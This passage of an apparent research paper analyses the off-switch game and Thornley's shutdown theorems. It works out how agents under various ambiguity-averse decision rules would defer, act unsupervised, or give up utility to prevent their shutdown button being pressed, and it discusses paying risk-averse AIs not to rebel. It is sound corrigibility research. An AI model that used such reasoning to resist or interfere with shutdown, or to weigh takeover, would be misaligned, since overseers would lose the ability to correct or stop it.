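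The human knows what the action is worth. If the human is rational in the sense the game requires, they approve the action when its utility is at least 0 and switch the robot off when its utility is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expected-utility robot then never does better than to defer, and that deferring is strictly best if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. With U for the action's utility, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

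E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

These are the expected gain the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the expected loss it would risk by acting without asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The advantage of asking is 8, the smaller of its gain over not booking (18) and its gain over booking at once (0.4 × 20). If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks,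 but the advantage is only 0.5.

The result depends on the human's reasons. If the human pressed at random, deferring would be worth a weighted average of the action's utility and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to lightning. The overseers in the sound-or-flawed example pressed this way, with the same probability whether or not the objective was flawed.

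Now suppose those overseers can tell whether the objective is flawed, and press the button exactly when it is. Deferring is then worth 10 if the objective is sound and 0 if it is flawed. The midpoint agent values deferring at 7, compared with 1 for running without oversight. The maxmin agent values it at 5, compared with −5 for running and 0 for shutdown. Both agents therefore defer and no longer disagree about the button.

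### Whether ambiguity-averse agents shun information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. The best-known version is by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument foreshadowed in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, as well as in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In symbols, an agent with probabilities p, which will learn which one of several events E has occurred before choosing an act f, has

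Σ p(E) × max over f of E[f | E] ≥ max over f of E[f]

The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing the best act given what the agent has learned, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The inequality holds because, after learning, the agent can still make the choice it would have made without learning.

Neth points out that Good assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Good also assumes that learning costs nothing and leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged. Real agents may fail to meet the Bayesian condition because exact updating is too hard to compute. Agents that give special weight to bad outcomes, and agents with imprecise probabilities, don't maximise expected utility. Neth says it is well known that ambiguity aversion leads to information aversion. An agent that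 would rather not know what Alice thinks has no reason to ask her, so an ambiguity-averse Rob is not guaranteed to defer.

We can test this in the game by setting the action's value at 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, then listing what each choice yields when the human is right and when the human is wrong.

| Choice | Good action, human right | Good action, human wrong | Bad action, human right | Bad action, human wrong |
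|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the human never errs, only the two columns in which the human is right remain. In both, deferring is at least as good as either acting or switching off. Any rule that respects dominance, meaning that it never ranks an act below another that does no better in any state, therefore accepts deferring. Expected utility, maximin, maxmin and the risk-averse theories that Neth mentions all respect dominance, so ambiguity aversion doesn't threaten the result in the simplest version of the game.

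If a maxmin agent's set of priors includes certainty that the action is bad, deferring and switching itself off are both worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent is indifferent between them and may switch itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the set is closed and every prior in it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. An expected-utility robot's single prior must meet the same condition.

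Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, reaches similar conclusions about medical decisions. For a maxmin decision maker, perfect information never has negative value, because once the facts are known, the best choice doesn't depend on the prior. It can also be worth more to a maxmin decision maker than to an expected-utility agent with any prior in the set. Suppose one treatment yields 1 in the first of two states and −1 in the second, another does the reverse, and the decision maker considers every probability possible. Without information, either treatment has a worst case of −1. With perfect information the decision maker always gets 1, so the information is worth 2, while under any single prior it is worth at most 1. (If the decision maker could choose by tossing a coin, the worst case without information would be 0, and the information would be worth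 1.) Ambiguity aversion can therefore either raise or lower the value an agent places on information.

Partial information is also harmless to a maxmin agent that compares complete plans in advance, provided that one of those plans is to ignore what it learns. Iskandar proves this and shows that the guarantee can fail for an agent that has to act on the signal. In Iskandar's example, doing nothing is worth 0, and an action yields 1 if two hidden facts match and −1 if they differ. The agent sees one of the facts. One prior in its set assigns probability 1 to the facts differing, and another assigns probability 1 to their matching. If the agent must take the action after one reading and do nothing after the other, its worst-case value is −1/2, so it would have been better off without the signal. An expected-utility agent that was sure the facts differ would also lose 1/2 under this constraint,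 so the loss comes from having to act on the signal.

An agent that defers is in the same position, as Neth observes. Deferring takes an option away, because Rob can't hear Alice reject the hotel and then book it anyway. If Rob were free to listen and then choose, the choice would be harder to predict. An ambiguity-averse agent may expect to react to the news in a way it now disapproves of, and so avoid the news. This can't happen if Alice never errs, because her approval rules out every state in which the booking is bad, and her rejection rules out every state in which it is good. Rob would then do what she said, whatever its priors.

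### When the human may be wrong

The dominance argument fails if the human can make mistakes. As the table shows, deferring is worse than acting if the human rejects a good action, and worse than switching off if the human approves a bad one. A decision rule that respects dominance can therefore recommend acting, switching off or deferring.

This happens without any ambiguity. Neth returns to the confident Rob, who puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90, and adds a probability ε that Alice's answer misleads Rob. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she likes. Asking is then worth

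0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking when ε is above about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice if it could choose afterwards, but would book the hotel whatever she said. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring if it is confident enough.

The threshold is so low partly because Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she hardly cares for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model error differently. Their human approves an action of utility U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), so most mistakes concern actions that matter little. A larger β means more mistakes. If Alice made errors this way in Neth's example, with β equal to 5, then by direct calculation she would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time, but asking her would still be worth about 40.2, more than booking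 at once. An overall error rate is therefore of little use to the agent unless it also knows which decisions the human gets wrong.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. Neth accepts that Rob, the robot in the off-switch game, is acting rationally by its own standards. Neth's objection is that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right objective, but if humans can err, designers have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. Making the robot believe that humans are always right would not help, since a robot with a false picture of human psychology would do badly at many other tasks.

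Human error may also come from the choice itself. Benavoli and colleagues argue that some options are incomparable to a person, who can't say either that one is better or that they are equally good. Someone forced to choose between them may choose differently on different days, which will look irrational to a robot that assumes there is always a best answer. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a robot with a boundedly rational human stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants.

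### How ambiguity can reverse the decision to defer

Wängberg and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the value of deferring to a human who errs. They note that, with only two options, any kind of irrationality can be described as a probability of picking the worse one. Benavoli and colleagues object that this unrealistically treats an irrational human as someone who deliberately minimises utility. The objection doesn't affect the calculation, which needs only the probability of an error.

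Let q be the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the human errs, whether the action is good or bad. With payoffs of 10 and −10,

value of acting = 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

value of deferring = 10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10(q − e)

Deferring is better than acting when e is less than 1 − q, the probability that the agent is wrong about its own action. So an expected-utility agent defers to a human who is less likely than it is to be wrong, as long as deferring is also better than switching itself off.

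A maxmin agent makes the same comparison using the worst end of each range. If any q can occur with any e in their ranges, it prefers to defer rather than act when the human's highest possible error rate is below the agent's own highest possible chance of being wrong. It can therefore defer when the midpoint agent would act, and vice versa. The two examples in this table are new.

| q | e | Midpoint agent: act | Midpoint agent: defer | Maxmin agent: act | Maxmin agent: defer |
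|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.45 | 4 | 5 |

Two agents each know that their action is good with probability 0.8, but don't know how reliable the human is. The midpoint agent assumes an error rate of 0.15 and defers. The maxmin agent assumes 0.3 and acts without asking. It would let the human speak first if it could still go ahead afterwards, but it refuses to be bound by an answer that might be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

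When the human's error rate is known to be 0.2 and the agent is uncertain about the action, the midpoint agent sets q at 0.845 and acts, while the maxmin agent sets q at 0.7 and defers. In this case, ambiguity aversion makes the agent easier to control.

Ambiguity aversion favours deferring if the agent's range for q is wider than its range for e, and acting if the range for e is wider. A fall of 0.1 in q lowers the agent's expected payoff by 2 if it acts and by 1 if it defers, because the human catches some of the bad actions. A rise of 0.1 in e lowers the payoff by 1 if the agent defers and has no effect if it acts. With a range of 0.7 to 0.99 for q and 0 to 0.3 for e, which are almost equally wide, the maxmin agent values both choices at 4.

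This slightly changes Neth's complaint about priors, because the designers of a maxmin agent need to choose the right worst cases rather than the right prior. They could err towards safety by giving the agent a wide range of doubt about its own actions, but the extra caution can lower its payoff. If q is really 0.95 in the second example, acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so the agent loses 1.5 each time it defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar loss for expected-utility robots, which are most useful when they are exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

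It would be easier to narrow the agent's range for the human's errors, and some errors matter more than others. Wängberg and colleagues allow a human's reliability to differ between good and bad actions. Suppose q is again 0.8, and the human never approves a bad action but wrongly rejects good ones between 0 and 30 per cent of the time. In the worst case deferring is worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6, and the maxmin agent acts without asking. If instead the human never rejects a good action but wrongly approves bad ones up to 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth at least 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, and the agent defers. An agent that is fairly confident in its actions is discouraged from deferring mainly by the possibility that the overseer is too strict. Evidence that overseers rarely reject good actions would therefore do more to keep the agent under their control than evidence that they rarely approve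 bad ones.

A more doubtful agent may switch itself off rather than act or defer. Suppose the overseers in the sound-or-flawed example misjudge the objective 40 per cent of the time. The midpoint agent defers, because it expects 1.8 from deferring and only 1 from running unsupervised. The maxmin agent values deferring at 5 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = −1, so it switches itself off. It would defer if it knew that the overseers were wrong less than a third of the time.

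## How the answer changes under other ambiguity-averse rules

Economists and statisticians have proposed several less extreme rules than maxmin expected utility for choosing without a single probability. Under these rules, an agent that is sure running is better would give up anything from 0.5 to 3.4 for the same reduction in its chance of shutdown.

This section reuses the main example, in which running is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0. Under Leave, the probability that the overseers press the shutdown button is 0.1 if they are lenient and 0.4 if they are strict, so the expected utility is 9 or 6. Under Prevent, the probability is 0.05 either way, so the expected utility is 9.5, minus any utility lost by taking that option. The midpoint agent would give up as much as 2.0 units of utility to choose Prevent, and the maxmin agent as much as 3.5. The rules below are well established, but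 applying them to shutdown is new, and so are all the calculations of how much utility each agent would give up.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed looking at the best case as well as the worst. Applied to a set of priors, the Hurwicz rule gives an act the value

w × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − w) × (highest expected utility)

where w measures pessimism. With w at 0.7, Leave is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9, and the price of prevention is 9.5 − 6.9 = 2.6. In general the price is 0.5 + 3w, so it rises steadily from 0.5 for a complete optimist to the maxmin price of 3.5 for a complete pessimist. At w = 0.5 the agent pays the same as the midpoint agent.

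Hurwicz's original rule used outcomes rather than expected utilities. In that form it is less pessimistic than maximin but shares its fault of ignoring how likely each outcome is. Leave and Prevent could each end in running or in shutdown, so both are worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the agent would give up nothing for Prevent. It would give up as much as 7 for an action that made shutdown impossible, however unlikely shutdown already was.

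### Smooth ambiguity

A maxmin agent pays 3.5 whether it thinks strict overseers are common or rare, as long as it thinks they are possible. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, let the agent say how likely each prior is to be the right one. The agent works out an act's expected utility under each prior, puts each result through a function φ, and averages:

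V(A) = Σ μ(p) · φ(expected utility of A under p)

Here μ(p) is the weight on prior p. If φ is a straight line, the agent averages the priors and maximises expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, the agent dislikes uncertainty about which prior is right. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this amounts to being more averse to risk about the right prior than to risk in a lottery with known odds. For example, a manager who gives a certain expert a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed may treat that guess more warily than a 20 per cent chance on a roulette wheel.

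Take equal weights on lenient and strict overseers, and let φ(v) = −exp(−v). Leave is then as good as a sure utility of

−ln(0.5 × exp(−9) + 0.5 × exp(−6)) ≈ 6.64

and the price is 9.5 − 6.64, or about 2.9. If the agent learned that only one overseer in ten was strict, its price would fall to about 1.6, while the maxmin agent's would stay at 3.5. So under this rule overseers can make the agent less resistant by showing that strictness is rare, without having to rule it out.

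The exponential form has a convenient property. Adding the same utility to every outcome never changes the agent's choices, and Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, apart from a straight line, only exponential functions have this property. With a logarithm for φ, the price would be 2.15, but it would fall to 2.01 if every outcome were worth 100 more. (Outside trivial cases, only the exponential form can also keep choices consistent over time without the agent taking account of what might have happened, as Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) show in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.)

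Replacing −exp(−v) with −exp(−av) and increasing a makes the agent more cautious. The price is 2.1 when a is 0.1, 2.9 when it is 1 and 3.4 when it is 10. In the limit, the agent follows the maxmin rule over the set of all priors with positive weight. Larger stakes have the same effect. If running were worth 1,000 and a were still 1, the agent would pay about 349 for Prevent, compared with 350 under maxmin and 200 at the midpoint. A designer who tested the agent on small stakes with a at 0.1 would find it nearly indifferent to ambiguity and might be surprised by its caution when the stakes were larger.

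Klibanoff and colleagues present the model as a way to separate an agent's beliefs, represented by the weights, from its caution, represented by φ. A maxmin set of priors combines the two. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes the separation, using Ellsberg-style thought experiments that he thinks undermine the model's axioms. The model's defenders reply that it handles his examples naturally. One difficulty with the original axioms is that they concern bets on which prior is right, and such bets may be hard to settle. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from preferences over ordinary acts, for the case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief might be reasonable for overseers who leave long logs and less so for a single committee that meets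 once.

### Paying a penalty for implausible probabilities

A set of priors has a hard edge. The maxmin agent takes a press probability of 0.40 as seriously as one of 0.25, and gives no thought at all to 0.41. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004), in *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity*, replace the edge with a penalty. The agent considers every probability distribution, but adds a penalty k(p) to the expected utility under p, and then takes the minimum:

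V(A) = the minimum, over all p, of (expected utility of A under p + k(p))

The agent values each option at its lowest total of expected utility plus penalty, so a distribution matters less when its penalty is larger. If the penalty k is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin. Suppose that k is zero for press probabilities under Leave from 0.1 to 0.4, and that the agent also allows 0.6 at a penalty of 1. Leave is then worth 4 + 1 = 5, and the most the agent would give up to prevent the press rises from 3.5 to 4.5. If the penalty were 2 or more, allowing 0.6 would make no difference.

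The multiplier preferences of the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent are another special case. Here the agent has one reference distribution, its best model of the world, and suspects that the model is somewhat wrong. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy between p and the reference, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The minimum then has a simple form:

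V(A) = −θ ln(expected value of exp(−u/θ) under the reference distribution)

With θ = 5 and a reference press probability of 0.25 under Leave, this gives

Leave: −5 ln(0.25 + 0.75 × exp(−2)) ≈ 5.23

Prevent: −5 ln(0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−2)) ≈ 8.61

The multiplier agent's price is about 3.4. This is close to the maxmin price, but for a different reason, since the multiplier agent also distrusts the 0.05 probability of a press under Prevent. Its least favourable distributions have a press probability of 0.71 under Leave and 0.28 under Prevent, and it adds back penalties of 2.3 and 1.4 respectively. If it trusted the 0.05, it would value Prevent at 9.5 and its price would be about 4.3. The formula doesn't distinguish well-documented probabilities from guesses, so the agent doubts both in the same way.

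Lowering θ makes the agent more suspicious, but doesn't always make it willing to give up more for Prevent. The most it would give up is close to 2.0 when θ is very large, rises to about 3.6 when θ is near 3.5, and then falls to zero as θ approaches zero. In that limit, the agent follows Wald's maximin rule and judges each action by the worst outcome the reference distribution allows. Prevent then has no advantage over Leave, because both allow shutdown. Large stakes also push the agent toward maximin. If running were worth a million and θ were still 5, the agent would give up only about 8 for Prevent, but nearly the whole million for an action that made shutdown impossible.

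So an agent's θ matters a good deal. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) gives axioms for the rule and shows how to measure its parameters from choices. In principle, a designer could use this to estimate θ before the agent had a real opportunity to interfere with its shutdown button.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested judging an act by how much better the agent could have done. An act's regret under a prior is the best expected utility available under that prior minus the act's own expected utility. An agent using minimax regret chooses the act whose largest regret across the priors is smallest.

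Suppose Prevent lowers the agent's payoff by c, where c is between 0.5 and 3.5. If the overseers are strict, an agent that chose Leave misses out on (9.5 − c) − 6 = 3.5 − c. If they are lenient, an agent that chose Prevent misses out on 9 − (9.5 − c) = c − 0.5. The two amounts are equal when c is 2.0, so the agent would give up at most 2.0 to choose Prevent. The midpoint agent has the same limit because, with two options, an agent using this rule compares its largest possible gain from switching with its largest possible loss.

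The match can fail when the agent has a third option. Suppose Prevent lowers the agent's payoff by 1.5, and the agent could also take on a project that lenient overseers would welcome and strict ones would probably shut down.

| Option | Value if overseers are lenient | Value if overseers are strict | Largest regret without the project | Largest regret with the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
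| Prevent | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Project | 11 | 3 | not available | 5 |

The agent interferes with its button when the project is unavailable but leaves the button alone when the project is available, even though it doesn't take on the project. An agent could therefore pass a shutdown test with one list of options and fail it after someone removes an option the agent was never going to use.

Minimax regret has no parameter for the degree of pessimism. When applied to states rather than priors, it ignores probabilities, as maximin does, but it sets a different limit on what the agent will give up for Prevent. The limit is 5, however small the risk of shutdown, if the agent rules out the state in which prevention backfires, and zero if it considers that state possible.

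### Bewley's unanimity rule

All the rules so far require the agent to rank Leave and Prevent. The economist Truman Bewley dropped that requirement. Under his unanimity rule, the agent prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set.

Prevent beats Leave under both priors only if its utility penalty is less than 0.5, because Leave is worth 9 under the lenient prior. Leave beats Prevent under both only if the penalty is more than 3.5. Between 0.5 and 3.5, the agent has no preference. This differs from indifference because slightly reducing the penalty would not make the agent prefer Prevent.

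The agent still has to do something, so Bewley added an inertia assumption, that the agent keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. If the status quo is Leave, the agent will give up at most 0.5 to prevent shutdown, a seventh of what the maxmin agent would give up and a quarter of what the midpoint agent would.

The agent will still give up some utility to interfere with the button, because Prevent makes a press less likely than Leave does under every prior in the set, even those with the most lenient overseers. The size of the reduction varies across priors, but it is always at least 0.05, which is worth 0.5 in utility. Ambiguity about the size therefore won't stop the agent from interfering when doing so loses it less than 0.5. To stop the agent when interfering loses it nothing, the set would have to include a prior under which Prevent makes a press no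 less likely.

Inertia also favors whatever the agent is already doing. If the agent starts with a safeguard that keeps the press probability at 0.05, perhaps because an engineer once let it ignore stop commands during maintenance, then Prevent is the status quo. The agent would switch to Leave only if keeping the safeguard reduced its payoff by more than 3.5, which is also the largest reduction a maxmin agent would accept to acquire the safeguard.

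*Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort 2019) builds on earlier work that connects Bewley's rule to maxmin. An agent can defend a preference to anyone who accepts its evidence if all its priors support that preference. Where the priors disagree and it has to choose, it can default to certainty, taking the unambiguous option unless every prior favours the ambiguous one. This fills the gaps in Bewley's ranking exactly as maxmin does. In the main example, Prevent is the unambiguous option because its odds are known, so the agent takes it at any cost up to 3.5. An agent with the same priors and evidence that instead defaults to the familiar option would take Prevent only at a cost of up to 0.5.

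### Risk aversion over resources

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion, which AI safety researchers have lately proposed as a safeguard. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last. Such a system would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The recommended utility function for w dollars is

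u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

with α at 0.01 as the running example. An AI with hostile goals might then prefer a modest wage to a gamble on taking over the world. If it gave rebellion a 50 per cent chance of success and gave its overseers a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise to pay, a promise of about $394 would be enough, however much it stood to gain by rebelling.

This agent maximises expected utility and needs a single probability for each outcome. *Risk-Averse AIs* counts maximising expected utility as an advantage because an agent that satisfies the standard axioms is safe from the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that are certain to leave an agent worse off. Such an agent therefore has less reason to abandon its attitude to risk on reflection. This argument doesn't fully apply to agents that follow the other rules. For example, maxmin violates the independence axiom,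 and Bewley's rule doesn't require every pair of options to be comparable.

At the shutdown button, though, the two attitudes can lead to the same choices. The multiplier formula ranks acts in the same order as the expected value of 1 − exp(−u/θ). So if utility is measured in dollars, an ordinary risk-averse agent with α = 0.2 and a press probability of 0.25 would also pay about 3.4 for Prevent. One way to distinguish risk aversion from maxmin is to convince both agents that the press probability under Leave is exactly 0.25. The maxmin agent's price then falls to 2.0, while the risk-averse agent's stays at 3.4.

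Risk aversion helps more when the overseers can compensate the agent for being shut down. Suppose running is worth an enormous sum, Prevent is free, and the overseers promise to spend x dollars on the agent's goals if they shut it down and it hasn't interfered. With α at 0.01 and a press probability of 0.25, Leave has an expected utility of about 1 − 0.25 × exp(−0.01x) and Prevent about 0.95. A promise of $161 is enough for the agent to choose Leave, provided it trusts the promise. A risk-neutral agent would require four-fifths of what running is worth. If the risk-averse agent also followed the maxmin rule, with press probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, the sum would rise only to $208.

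Ambiguity about the promise is a bigger obstacle. In the $394 example, a maxmin agent that thinks the chance of payment is between 0.41 and 0.61 would use 0.41. That is below the 0.5 chance of a successful rebellion, so no sum would be large enough. If the rebellion's chance of success were ambiguous instead, between 0.3 and 0.7, a reliable 51 per cent chance of about $89 would be enough.

Training on lotteries with stated odds might also fail to carry over to choices where nobody states the odds. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an AI trained this way might be risk-averse when playing roulette but not when considering rebellion. The proposed remedy is to pay the AI during ordinary training by a formula that links its payments to its rewards, which doesn't require the trainers to know what probabilities the AI assigns.

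### The prices compared

The second column of prices below covers the reversed example, in which the press probability is exactly 0.25 under Leave and either 0 or 0.4 under Prevent. The smooth rule again weights the two priors equally, and the multiplier agent's reference probability under Prevent is 0.2.

| Rule | Price when Leave is ambiguous | Price when Prevent is ambiguous | What moves the rule towards the worst case |
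|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the midpoint | 2.0 | 0.5 | A more pessimistic estimate |
| Maxmin expected utility | 3.5 | −1.5 | A wider set of priors, up to Wald's maximin |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.7 | 2.6 | −0.3 | A weight closer to 1, up to maxmin |
| Smooth ambiguity | 2.9 | −0.8 | A more concave φ or larger stakes, up to maxmin |
| Multiplier, θ = 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 | A smaller θ or larger stakes, up to Wald's maximin |
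| Minimax regret | 2.0 | 0.5 | No such setting |
| Bewley with inertia, Leave as status quo | 0.5 | −1.5 | A wider set of priors makes the agent keep to the status quo more often |

Most of the ambiguity-averse agents leave the button alone when they can't tell whether interference would work, but the multiplier agent interferes. It compares reference probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2, treats them as equally doubtful, and gives up slightly more than the midpoint agent does in order to interfere. The Hurwicz agent leaves the button alone only if its weight on the worst case is above 0.625.

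Bewley's rule with inertia gives the lowest price in the first column and ties with maxmin for the lowest in the second. In the reversed example, Leave is both the familiar option and the one with known odds, so inertia and defaulting to certainty lead to the same choice. They conflict in the main example, where the agent knows exactly how well interference works but not how its overseers will behave.

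## Whether worst-case rules escape the theorems about shutdown buttons

Thornley proves three theorems which together suggest that a useful agent will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button if it meets a few conditions that look harmless. Designers can therefore be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if the agent violates at least one of those conditions. Maximin violates one, and so does maxmin expected utility in some cases, but neither rule makes an agent neutral about being shut down. The theorems are published, but the tests of worst-case rules against them, including the examples, are new.

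### The First Theorem and the chance of a press

The First Theorem covers an agent choosing among Leave, Prevent and Cause when these actions change only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably choose Prevent. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably choose Cause. Thornley describes these outcomes as lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the agent's possible histories. The theorem has six conditions:

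- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step, and uses this to work out what each action leads to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care how a given amount of probability is divided between them.
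- Transitivity.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

The proof relies mainly on Better Chances. Choosing Prevent moves probability from the pressed outcome to the unpressed one, so by Better Chances, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome prefers Prevent.

With a single prior, maxmin expected utility is ordinary expected utility, so the theorem applies unchanged. With a range of press probabilities, it doesn't apply directly, because Thornley gives the agent one probability for each outcome, but we can prove a similar result. Suppose the agent is sure that running is better, its set of priors is closed, and every prior in the set makes a press less likely under Prevent than under Leave. Prevent's worst case is the prior that makes a press most likely under Prevent. That prior makes a press even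 more likely under Leave, so Leave's worst case is worse, and the agent chooses Prevent if Prevent has no other downside. By the same reasoning, a maxmin agent that is sure shutdown is better chooses Cause.

The maxmin agent that left the button alone because interfering might backfire is not a counterexample, since the theorem assumes that Prevent makes a press less likely. The agent would interfere once it found a reliable way to prevent a press.

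Maximin violates Better Chances. The agent prefers running to being shut down, but doesn't care whether its chance of running is 0.6 or 0.95. This is why the amount it would give up to prevent shutdown was all or nothing.

For each condition of the theorems, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent under control. Maximin does badly on both counts, because it gives the agent no reason to work and makes it willing to give up almost anything for a method that is certain to prevent shutdown.

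### The Second Theorem and sure outcomes

According to the Second Theorem, useful agents will usually care whether someone presses the button. The First Theorem would matter less if they seldom cared. The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y.

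Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and discover from zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when two lives are the same length. It can then be indifferent between each short life and at most one of the six long lives, which makes at most six of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it cares when it is shut down.

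Maximin and maxmin both assign each option a number and rank options by it, so they meet all three conditions. They also rank sure outcomes exactly as expected utility does. A maximin agent that is indifferent between a 0.4 and a 0.05 chance of a press still has at least 30 preferences between short and long lives, but it acts on them only if it can rule out the worse outcome.

Of the rival rules, minimax regret breaks the Option Set Independence condition, as the example of the unused project showed, and Bewley's unanimity rule breaks Completeness. But neither rule breaks its condition when comparing sure outcomes. Minimax regret measures two sure outcomes on the same list against the same best alternative under each prior, so the one with higher utility always has the lower maximum regret, whatever else is on the list. Every prior gives a sure outcome the same utility, so Bewley's rule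 can always compare two of them. Agents following either rule therefore have the same 30 or more preferences.

### The Third Theorem and patience

Preventing a button press usually takes time and resources, so an agent that prefers to keep running might still decide not to interfere. The Third Theorem suggests that this won't protect us from patient agents. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it is shut down. It also assumes the agent is patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later.

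Suppose the agent would rather discover 40 facts now and 65 later than 50 now and 50 later, but prefers 50 and 50 to 60 and 35. Now compare 50 and 50 with discovering 50 facts and then being shut down. If the agent prefers 50 and 50, then by transitivity it also prefers 40 and 65 to the shutdown, so it would give up 10 facts now to avoid being shut down. If it prefers the shutdown, then it also prefers the shutdown to 60 and 35, so it would give up 10 facts now to be shut down. If it is indifferent, it would make both trades.

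Every option in this argument has a certain outcome, so an agent's attitude to ambiguity can't change the result. All the ambiguity-averse rules considered so far rank sure outcomes the same way expected utility does, and the theorem applies to all of them.

The theorem doesn't directly show what an agent would give up in practice, because real interference usually changes only the chance that the button is pressed. An expected-utility or maxmin agent that would trade 10 facts for certain survival will also trade something for better odds. A maximin agent may make the first trade and refuse the second, because its preferences violate Better Chances.

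### When ambiguity makes the agent hedge

Maxmin expected utility can also violate Better Chances, but only if the agent is unsure about the value of both running and shutdown. Suppose that after the shutdown button is pressed, the overseers will give the agent's job to another model. In state 1, only the current agent does the job properly, so running is worth 10 and shutdown 0. In state 2, only the replacement does, so running is worth 0 and shutdown 10. The probability of state 1 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

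A maxmin agent values running for certain at 3, because the probability of state 1 may be only 0.3. It also values shutdown for certain at 3, because the probability of state 2 may be just as low. But if someone presses the button with probability 0.5, independently of the state, the agent expects 5 in either state, so it prefers a half chance of a press to certain running or certain shutdown. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this kind of hedging, and here the random button press provides the hedge.

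For any press probability p up to 0.5, the worst case is that state 1 has probability 0.3, and the value is

0.3 × 10(1 − p) + 0.7 × 10p = 3 + 4p

Above p = 0.5, the value is 7 − 4p, which falls as p increases. If an expected-utility agent considers the two states equally likely, it values every p at 5.

| Press probability | Midpoint agent | Maxmin agent, press independent of the state | Maxmin agent, any link between press and state possible |
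|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

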